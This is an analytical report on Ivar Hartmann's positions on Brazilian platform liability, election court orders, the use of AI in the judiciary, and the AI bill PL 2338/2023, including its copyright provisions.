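Daniel Dias answered this argument at the hearing. He spoke for an association of digital inclusion centres, but drew on discussions at Hartmann's former centre, FGV's Center for Technology and Society. Dias argued that belief in a chilling effect, in which fear of liability suppresses lawful speech, rests more on intuition than data. He cited the German constitutional judge Martin Eifert, who had found excessive deletion in automated copyright procedures but no proof of it in manual ones. Dias added that abuse also silences people. In a Norwegian survey of about 50,000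 social media users, women who had been attacked online were more likely to stop giving their opinions there.

The evidence in Hartmann's study does not fully answer this objection, because its two empirical sources on chilling effects both concern American copyright notices, where critics already accept that the problem exists. But Eifert's distinction is less reassuring than Dias suggests, because most moderation on large platforms begins with software. YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in one quarter of 2020, and about 95% of these removals began with an automated flag. The copyright evidence may therefore apply to other content more than the critics accept.

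Hartmann and colleagues also warn that lawmakers overestimate this software. In a separate project, researchers interviewed more than fifty members of Congress, judges, officials and journalists in Brazil about abusive content, and none of the interviewees mentioned the accuracy or transparency of automated moderation. The study says AI was years away from replacing human moderators, but it relies on a 2019 report. Language models have since become much better at interpreting context, which weakens this part of the argument more than the part about financial incentives.

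Hartmann also argues that platforms already have commercial reasons to remove abuse, since it drives away users and advertisers. When he and his co-authors presented the study at Insper, the economist Silvia Fagá de Almeida disagreed. She told Toranzo that controversial posts can increase engagement, which platforms use to sell advertising. Both incentives probably exist, and their balance may differ between an advertiser's product page and a political quarrel. Anderson Schreiber, a civil law professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, used the engagement point against the first argument. He told the hearing that if platforms profit from keeping posts online, they won't delete them at every unfounded complaint.

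Schreiber also made the strongest case for victims. An insulted person had to hire a lawyer and wait for a judge while the post spread, although the company could have removed it at once. Copyright owners and victims of leaked intimate images did not have to wait, so the law protected an author's financial interests better than an ordinary person's honour. He thought the person whose post the platform removes should bear the burden of suing, rather than the victim.

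Hartmann had explained this objection fairly to Toranzo in 2022, including the point about speed, but the published study contains no answer to it. At the hearing, João Quinelato of the Brazilian Institute of Civil Law proposed a compromise that addresses part of Hartmann's concern. He would require a court order only where the illegality was unclear, and make platforms liable if they knew of flagrantly illegal content and left it up. But the platform would first have to decide which posts were flagrantly illegal, and could have to pay damages if it got this wrong.

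### Did his view change?

Hartmann consistently defended Article 19 from 2019 to 2023, but he became more critical of the companies. In a July 2022 interview with Cordeiro, *Tribunais não podem ser única esperança contra conteúdo abusivo nas redes*, he said that ten years of self-regulation had produced terrible results. He wanted legislation to set clear rules of procedure and force platforms to let users and organised civil society take part in moderation, rather than leaving this to the companies' generosity. This extends the procedural framework he published in 2020.

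In the same interview he said that courts were not the best place to fight hate speech. That is compatible with defending Article 19 if the article is understood as a limit on damages rather than a plan for moderation. A company could always remove a post without a court order, and usually did. Google's *Audiência Pública de 28 e 29 de março de 2023* (2023), its presentation to the STF, counted 1,724 judicial removal requests between July 2021 and June 2022, and more than a million videos removed in Brazil under the company's own policies in 2022. These figures come from an interested party and count different things, but the gap is very large.

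Nicolo Zingales, who edited a book on content moderation with Hartmann, changed his position more. In 2015 he had praised Article 19 as a possible model for other countries. In 2023, speaking for FGV's Center for Technology and Society, he told the STF that he had been somewhat optimistic, that power had since become concentrated in a few companies, and that their algorithms actively recommended harmful posts. He suggested that a platform should lose its protection if users could not understand or control its recommendations. Dias, Belli and colleagues, including Zingales, likewise trace Article 19 to the social and economic conditions of an earlier internet.

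Hartmann's study expresses some of the same concern and argues that regulating recommendations would have far more impact than stricter liability for posts. Zingales, however, would make platforms liable for taking too little care over systemic risks, while Hartmann feared that broader liability would lead to more deletions.

No statement by Hartmann on the 2025 ruling is readily available. The ruling keeps the court-order rule for crimes against honour, the kind of dispute for which he designed his test of communicative capacity. Its procedural duties also resemble those he has long recommended. But it departs from his position by making notice enough for platform liability over most other unlawful content.

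### The estimate of economic losses

Hartmann and his three co-authors also tried to quantify the drawbacks of stricter liability. They used data from SaferNet, a Brazilian organisation that receives complaints about online human rights violations. Between 2006 and 2021, more than 80% of the complaints about the main social networks ended with the network deleting the profile. Hartmann and his co-authors assumed that the remaining complaints, almost 20%, were unfounded and that fear of liability would lead networks to act on them too.

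To estimate how many profiles this would affect, they took Facebook's worldwide removals, assigned Brazil a share based on its number of users, and converted posts into profiles. They then multiplied the result by revenue per user and scaled it up to the whole market. A second version assumed that networks would return to their behaviour before the Marco Civil instead of deleting every reported profile.

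| Assumption | Lost revenue per year | Lost market value |
|---|---|---|
| Networks delete every reported profile | 56.3 million reais | 27.6 billion reais |
| Networks behave as they did before 2014 | 47.2 million reais | 23.1 billion reais |

The revenue loss of 47.2 million reais is small. It would be between 0.3% and 1% of the market's annual revenue, which the article gives as about 4.5 billion reais in one place and 16.5 billion in another.

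The loss of market value that made the headline, 27.6 billion reais, is about 490 times larger than the 56.3 million and looks like an error of scale. The 56.3 million is 1.25% of 4.5 billion reais, while the 27.6 billion is 1.25% of 2.2 trillion, roughly Facebook's worldwide value in May 2022. The calculation therefore seems to apply the share of users lost in Brazil to the value of the whole company, although Brazil had only about 5% of its users.

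To estimate the loss to consumers, they used American experiments on how much money people would accept to give up Facebook. In one, the median answer was 48 dollars a month in 2016 and 38 dollars in 2017. They adjusted these values to Brazilian incomes and multiplied them by the 1.7 million users they expected Facebook to lose, which gave an annual loss of between 532 million and 4.1 billion reais, or roughly 310 to 2,400 reais per person. This treats everyone who loses a profile as losing Facebook altogether, though many would open another account.

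More seriously, the study assumes the behaviour it is meant to test. It calculates what would happen if networks deleted more profiles, but has no direct evidence that a notice rule would make them do so. The comparison with the years before 2014 helps a little, but other things changed on social networks in that period. The study also puts no value on the harm to victims that quicker removal would prevent. It concludes that there is no evidence a stricter rule would improve welfare, but it could not have found any because it left out the main benefit.

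### The Fake News Bill and advertising libraries

Congress had meanwhile been considering a different approach in the Fake News Bill (PL 2630/2020). Senator Alessandro Vieira introduced it in May 2020, and the Senate passed it on 30 June by 44 votes to 32, according to Wikipedia's *Brazilian Congressional Bill No. 2630*. Opponents called it the Censorship Bill. In the Chamber of Deputies, its rapporteur had the vote postponed in May 2023, and Wikipedia still lists the bill as pending.

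The bill's April 2023 version covered social networks, search engines and instant messaging. It exempted online shops, closed video meetings, non-profit encyclopedias, scientific repositories and open-source software platforms, according to IDP (2023), a Brasília law school. Its central obligation was a duty of care, under which companies would have had to work to prevent the spread of certain illegal content instead of only responding to complaints. They would also have been jointly liable for damage caused by users' posts they distributed as paid advertising. The STF's 2025 ruling introduced similar rules before the bill had passed.

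No public statement by Hartmann for or against particular provisions of the bill is readily available. His general position offers grounds for both support and criticism. In 2022 he asked legislators for requirements of fair procedure and transparency, but he also warns of excessive deletion, which a broad duty of care could produce. ITS Rio's *9 pontos de atenção sobre o PL das Fake News (PL 2630/20)* (2022) objected that the bill extended parliamentary immunity to social networks and so made it harder to moderate posts by members of Congress. That clause would fit Hartmann's theory especially badly, because his test gives the least protection to speakers with the largest audiences, who include many politicians.

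He makes a narrower proposal in *Combining Ad Libraries with Fact Checking to Increase Transparency of Misinformation*. An ad library is a searchable public archive of the advertisements a platform has carried, often with the buyer's name and an estimate of how many people saw each one. Fact-checkers publish verdicts on claims but seldom know who paid to spread those claims. Someone with both records could take a claim that checkers had found false, find the advertisements that repeated it, and see who bought them.

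Joining the records in this way would identify the buyer without a removal order, which suits Hartmann's preference for transparency over prohibition. It would also help victims under the 2025 ruling, which presumes platforms liable for unlawful advertisements. But it would not cover unpaid posts, and it could miss influencers whom an advertiser pays directly. The original bill, Senado Federal's *PL 2630/2020* (2020), covered those influencers by defining sponsored content as anything a person posts in exchange for money or something of monetary value. Matching the records is also difficult because the same false claim can be worded in many ways, and an advertisement may quote a claim to deny it.

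### Court orders in the 2022 election

Elections strain the court-order model most, because a false story can do its damage within days. In 2018 and for most of the 2022 campaign, parties found links to false stories themselves and asked the electoral court, the TSE, to order their removal. Miguel Novaes, a lawyer for the Workers' Party, told the 2023 hearing that this process had removed posts with more than a billion views in 2018 but had not solved the problem satisfactorily.

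On 20 October 2022, ten days before the presidential run-off, the TSE gave itself wider powers in Resolution 23.714, which banned claims about the electoral process that were known to be untrue or seriously taken out of context. Platforms had two hours to obey a removal order, or one hour around election day. They faced fines of 100,000 to 150,000 reais for each hour of delay, far more than the fines Peck Pinheiro described. The TSE could also suspend accounts that systematically spread disinformation.

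The most unusual power allowed the TSE's president to order platforms to remove posts with the same content as one the full court had already ruled against, without a new lawsuit or a request from anyone. Novaes wanted platforms to go further and remove such posts on their own initiative. Removing copies in these ways makes enforcement much faster, but someone has to decide which posts are the same, and a news report or a joke may repeat a false claim without asserting it.

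Hartmann's article on that election, *The pitfalls of judicial intervention on disinformation*, appeared in *Information, Communication and Society* in 2026, according to Notre Dame Law School. Its critical title is consistent with what he told Cordeiro three months before the vote. He said that relying on courts meant letting very few people decide what was true, and that there was no quantitative evidence from Latin America that courts had systematically reduced hate speech. He also thought courts were aiming at the wrong target, because the problem was less individual posts than the online groups where hatred flourished. The Workers' Party took a similar view of the target in 2022, when it asked the TSE to act against a whole network of accounts, though Hartmann preferred to rely on organised groups of users rather than a court.

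Alexandre Pacheco da Silva of FGV's law school in São Paulo defended the TSE's role at the 2023 hearing, although he agreed with Hartmann about Article 19. He argued that the court had worked out in public what difficult terms such as "known to be untrue" meant. Without a court, he said, candidates and parties would have demanded that platforms delete all criticism of their side, even lawful criticism, and the companies would have decided behind closed doors. This is a good reply to the complaint about centralisation, because a platform's moderation team is also a small group, and voters can't read its reasons. It applies better to contested rulings, in which both sides are heard, than to the power over copies, which the court's president could use alone.

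Novaes accepted that platforms had obeyed the TSE's orders in 2022 and that false stories had spread anyway. He concluded that platforms should have to act before a judge tells them to. What happened in 2022 also supports Hartmann's doubts about how much courts can achieve. It does not show that users would have done better, since no Brazilian election has tested user moderation on that scale.

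## Artificial intelligence in the courts and Brazil's AI bill

Brazilian courts have announced more than 100 projects that use AI. Those of the Supreme Court (STF) began with sorting cases and have moved on to drafting text. Belli, Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *Courting AI*, describe four of its systems:

- Victor (2018) reads incoming appeals and suggests which of 27 common constitutional issues each one raises. The STF put its accuracy at 95%.
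- RAFA 2030 (2022) matches cases to the United Nations' development goals.
- VitorIA (2023) groups similar cases, including those whose common issue nobody has yet defined.
- MARIA (2024) is a generative system. It drafts summaries of votes and of the facts in appeals, and a first analysis of complaints about matters on which the STF already has a precedent.

The National Council of Justice (CNJ) replaced its 2020 rules on AI with Resolution 615 in 2025. Judges and their staff may use generative AI, preferably through the court's own access, and may take out private subscriptions if they have been trained in the risks. The AI may only assist the judge, who remains responsible for the decision. Nobody may put confidential documents into an outside system without anonymising or otherwise securing them. A court must correct a tool that discriminates, and stop using it if it can't be corrected.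 When generative AI helps to draft a ruling, the court must automatically record its use, but the judge need not mention it in the ruling.

### Hartmann on AI and court data

Ivar Hartmann's remarks concern the data AI needs and the people who oversee it. In readily available sources, he does not say which judicial tasks AI should perform or which the law should forbid. The "Hartmann" cited in work on Victor is a different person, Fabiano Hartmann Peixoto of the University of Brasília.

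He has long argued that courts must keep their records open to automated collection. In testimony in April 2022 (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022), he also proposed that companies report periodically how many decisions they make with AI and how many people these decisions affect. He did not mention courts, but the same count would be possible for them if the CNJ published the figures from the records that Resolution 615 requires.

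Such figures would also help test the argument by Belli and colleagues that MARIA's summaries can steer even a judge who reviews them carefully, because the tool has already selected the facts that seem to matter. Researchers could compare rulings made with and without a generated draft, but the results would be hard to interpret because judges choose when to use the tool and may reserve it for easy cases.

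Hartmann also told the senators' advisers that lawyers who regulate AI need more than ordinary knowledge of statistics and data science. He compared them to tax lawyers, who he said should not practise tax law if they cannot read an accounting spreadsheet. One bill required AI to be "neutral", which he thought showed how little its drafters knew about the technology.

Insper held a conference on law and big data in May 2023, but Toranzo's *Dados estruturados para uso em modelos de IA são o principal desafio* quotes only Hartmann's colleague Saylon Pereira. Pereira said that collecting court records is just the first step. The records come from systems that classify cases differently, so researchers must reorganise them for each question. The CNJ was building a common database, Datajud, to reduce this work, but at the time it covered only a few years.

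### Teaching students to extract damages

Hartmann has been more specific about what software can do with judgments once someone has collected them. In 2024, second-year law students at Insper wrote programs to analyse 110,000 judgments for the law firm Demarest. According to Toranzo (2024), in *Alunos de Direito do Insper criam software para análise de decisões judiciais*, the firm wanted help with mass litigation, the large volumes of similar lawsuits that companies face from consumers. Hartmann described the task in stages:

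1. The program reads the text of each judgment.
2. It keeps the judgments that order someone to pay material damages, for financial loss, or moral damages, for harm such as distress or humiliation.
3. It extracts the amounts.
4. It turns them into statistics that lawyers can use, such as the typical award for a certain kind of complaint.

The students wrote their programs in Python, and some used generative AI for part of the filtering and extraction. Demarest's lawyers taught two classes on procedure and damages, met each group, and offered prizes of 10,000 and 5,000 reais.

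The second and third stages are harder than they look because a judgment contains many amounts that are not awards. Suppose two customers sue a telephone company that cut off their line. The table shows how a program could misread the judgment.

| What the judgment contains | Correct reading | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The customers ask for 20,000 reais | A claim, not an award | The program records 20,000 |
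| The judge cites an earlier award of 10,000 | Another case | The program records 10,000 |
| The company must refund "the amount paid" | Material damages, with the figure elsewhere in the text | The program finds no material damages |
| The company must pay 5,000 to each customer | 10,000 in moral damages | The program records 5,000 |
| The company must pay 300 a day until it restores the line | A penalty for delay | The program adds 300 to the damages |

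A few such errors can distort the mean. If 100 judgments each award 5,000 reais and the program records the 20,000 claimed instead of the award in ten of them, the mean rises to 6,500. The median stays at 5,000, so it is the safer figure to report.

Generative AI handles varied wording better, but it may return an amount that appears nowhere in the judgment. A program can catch that error by searching the text for the amount. This search doesn't show whether an amount that does appear was the award or the claim, so someone still has to check a sample by hand. Toranzo gives no error rates for the students' programs.

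Even perfect extraction would show only part of what consumers receive, because cases that settle produce no award and an appeal court may later change the amount. The statistics also help companies more than customers. A company that knows the usual award can offer to settle for just below it, while a customer who sues once seldom has that information. Hartmann presented the course as giving graduates an advantage in a profession that increasingly relies on technology, and did not discuss this imbalance.

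### What Hartmann asked the Senate for

Hartmann gave his fullest statement on AI regulation on 28 April 2022, in testimony to a commission of jurists that the Senate had asked to rewrite several earlier bills. The most prominent bill, PL 21/2020, consisted largely of principles. Hartmann called principles necessary but insufficient, and said regulation was already late because researchers had documented AI systems that restricted fundamental rights in Brazil.

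Facial recognition was one of his examples. He had found that public bodies in several Latin American countries justified police use of it by citing clauses that exempt public security from data protection law. The authorities treated these clauses as permission, although they only exempt public security from one law.

Hartmann rejected the choice between regulating AI's risks and granting rights, arguing that the Constitution already gives people rights that apply to AI and that lawsuits after the event cannot deal with every risk. He wanted concrete duties that varied by sector and took effect gradually, with prior licensing in a few fields such as self-driving vehicles. He suggested a lighter duty for advertising algorithms, under which companies would regularly disclose what kinds of AI targeting they sell, without revealing code or data.

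He also opposed basing AI rules on the precautionary principle, which favours restricting an activity before science has established its harm. He thought the principle suited technologies that affect large ecosystems, and that applying it to AI would restrict companies in ways nobody could foresee.

Hartmann's most contestable proposal was to exempt companies from strict liability, which does not depend on fault, if they chose to adopt a set of good practices and had a public body verify them. A company that was later sued would pay only if it had been at fault. He said AI systems are unpredictable by design, so the law should require companies to take particular precautions rather than guarantee results. He said the idea came from the existing literature, and he would have extended it to consumer cases.

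Suppose an online shop's system wrongly identifies a customer as a fraudster and closes her account. Under strict liability, she has to prove her loss and its cause. Under Hartmann's proposal, she would also have to prove that the shop was careless, even though the shop has all the technical records and a certificate of good practice. The proposal gives companies a strong reason to accept inspection, but whether it is fair to her depends on how demanding the practices are and whether she can obtain the records.

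Hartmann wanted a new, independent agency to do the verifying. The lawyer Ana Paula Bialer told the same hearing that existing regulators should each handle AI in their own sector, because no single body could understand all of health, electricity and telecommunications. She preferred incentives for self-regulation, with stricter control if that failed. The computer scientist Virgílio Almeida doubted that Brazil could staff a new agency, because it had struggled to set up its data protection authority, the ANPD.

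Hartmann answered Bialer's point in part by suggesting that the agency could advise other regulators. The shortage of specialists may even support his argument, since under a sectoral system every regulator would have to compete for them. José Renato Laranjeira, speaking for a coalition of digital rights groups, suggested the cheaper option of making the ANPD the coordinator.

### How the AI bill classifies risk

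The jurists' work led to PL 2338/2023, which Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced. The version the Senate approved in December 2024 bans excessive-risk systems and imposes extra duties on high-risk ones. These duties include assessing a system's likely effects and taking measures against discriminatory bias, according to Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet. A system's risk category depends on its use rather than its technology. For example, facial recognition may be low risk when it unlocks a phone and high risk when it monitors crowds in public (Brasil de Fato, 2024).

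The Senate text classes AI in the administration of justice as high risk if it both helps judges investigate facts or apply the law and endangers individual liberties or the democratic rule of law. It excludes systems that support administrative work. The extra duties would probably not apply to RAFA 2030, which only labels cases. MARIA is harder to classify, because summarising an appeal looks like clerical work but can influence how a judge applies the law. Belli and colleagues expect the bill, once it passes, to become the main instrument governing AI in the courts, above the CNJ's resolution. The Senate also considered a separate proposal, PL 266/2024, on AI that assists doctors, lawyers and judges. The rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, examined it together with the main bill.

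The bill follows much of Hartmann's general advice by combining rights with duties that depend on risk. At an October 2023 hearing recorded in Senado Federal's *11ª* (2023), Marcela Mattiuzzo of Ibrac, an institute for competition and consumer law, objected that the bill gave people the same rights against every system, however small its risk. Her concern was how to fit the two approaches together, which Hartmann had not explained when he argued for using both.

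The Senate took a different approach on two other points. It gave the coordinating role to the ANPD, as Laranjeira had suggested, and let sector regulators keep their own powers. It also kept consumer claims under the ordinary consumer code, without the exception from strict liability that Hartmann had proposed.

Business groups wanted fewer obligations. Brasil de Fato attributed a failed committee vote in 2024 partly to lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry. The industry federation of Minas Gerais, FIEMG (2025), accepted that a law was needed because companies face uncertainty without one, but asked for clear rules that encourage innovation. Hartmann had similarly argued that his liability proposal would give companies more legal certainty than they had.

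### Copyright and the European model

By April 2024 Hartmann was largely satisfied with the bill. He told Cordeiro, in *De Bruxelas a Brasília*, that academics had generally considered the first version disastrous, but that the new one was very good and drew heavily on European law. He still saw a gap in its treatment of copyright, the subject of an editorial he had just published with Tito Rendas, a copyright scholar at the Catholic University in Lisbon.

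Developers train generative models on vast numbers of texts, images and recordings, many of them under copyright. In *From Brussels to Brasília* (2024), Rendas and Hartmann recommend two rules that the EU had added to its AI Act. The first requires the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with European copyright law, which lets companies analyse works they can lawfully access unless the copyright owner has opted out. The second requires the developer to publish a detailed summary of its training material.

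The rules are meant to work together. For example, if a novelist who sells her books online attaches a notice forbidding their use for training, a developer must leave them out, and she can check its summary for signs that it did not. She will learn little if the summary names only broad collections of data. Rendas and Hartmann called the Brazilian bill timid on the level of detail required and wanted it to follow the EU.

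Cordeiro describes the European rule as requiring developers to ask owners for specific permission, but the rule is an opt-out, so an owner who does nothing has allowed the use.

The EU also applies the opt-out to models trained elsewhere if a company offers them on the European market. Otherwise a developer could avoid the rule by training abroad. Rendas and Hartmann wrote that time would tell how successful, or how naive, this attempt would be. Brazil would find it harder to copy, because a company has less to lose by withholding a model from a smaller market.

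In April 2024 a group of rights holders, including the record industry association Pro-Música Brasil (2024) and bodies representing film, publishing and journalism, urged senators to add protection for creators. The original bill had instead authorised some automated use of works, as the law firm Campos Thomaz (2023) explained in a memorandum. The Senate then wrote a new section, Articles 62 to 66, which goes beyond the European rules.

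| Issue | EU rules | Senate text of the AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial training on protected works | Allowed unless the owner opts out | The owner may forbid it |
| Payment to owners | No general duty | The developer must pay for the use |
| Disclosure | Detailed summary of training material | Published summary of protected works, subject to trade secrets |
| Research bodies, museums and libraries | May analyse works for research | May use works automatically under Article 63 |

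The duty to publish a summary addresses part of Rendas and Hartmann's criticism, although the exception for trade secrets could leave the summary vague. The two rules they recommended did not include a duty to pay. Hartmann told Cordeiro that if Europe had found a solution that protected authors, other countries should follow it, through legislation or court decisions. Brazil's senators chose a solution that would protect authors more than Europe's does, at a higher cost to developers.

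Even so, some rights holders consider the section too permissive. A presentation to a Câmara dos Deputados hearing in September 2025 argued that Article 63 breaks the three-step test in the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. The test limits exceptions to certain special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work and do not unreasonably harm the author. The presentation objected that Article 63 allows large-scale use by many kinds of institution and at every stage of development. The objection would apply more strongly to the model Rendas and Hartmann favour, because the European opt-out rule also lets commercial developers use works.

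Another set of slides on the bill, which the Câmara dos Deputados published on its website, contains the more practical suggestion of a central register of rights holders and their opt-outs. This would address a weakness of the European approach, which requires authors to make their refusal visible to every developer. The slides also list tax credits for generative AI companies that use protected content, and secondary liability for distributors if a developer fails to disclose its training material.

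### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). A special committee held hearings that year, which the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil reviewed in *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo (*Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*). Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first.

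By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). That month the Brazilian Bar Institute (IAB), in its *Indicação 76/2026* (2026), discussed the possibility that deputies would delete the copyright section, which would remove the duty to pay and the training summary that Hartmann had wanted. On 1 October 2026 the bill was still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).
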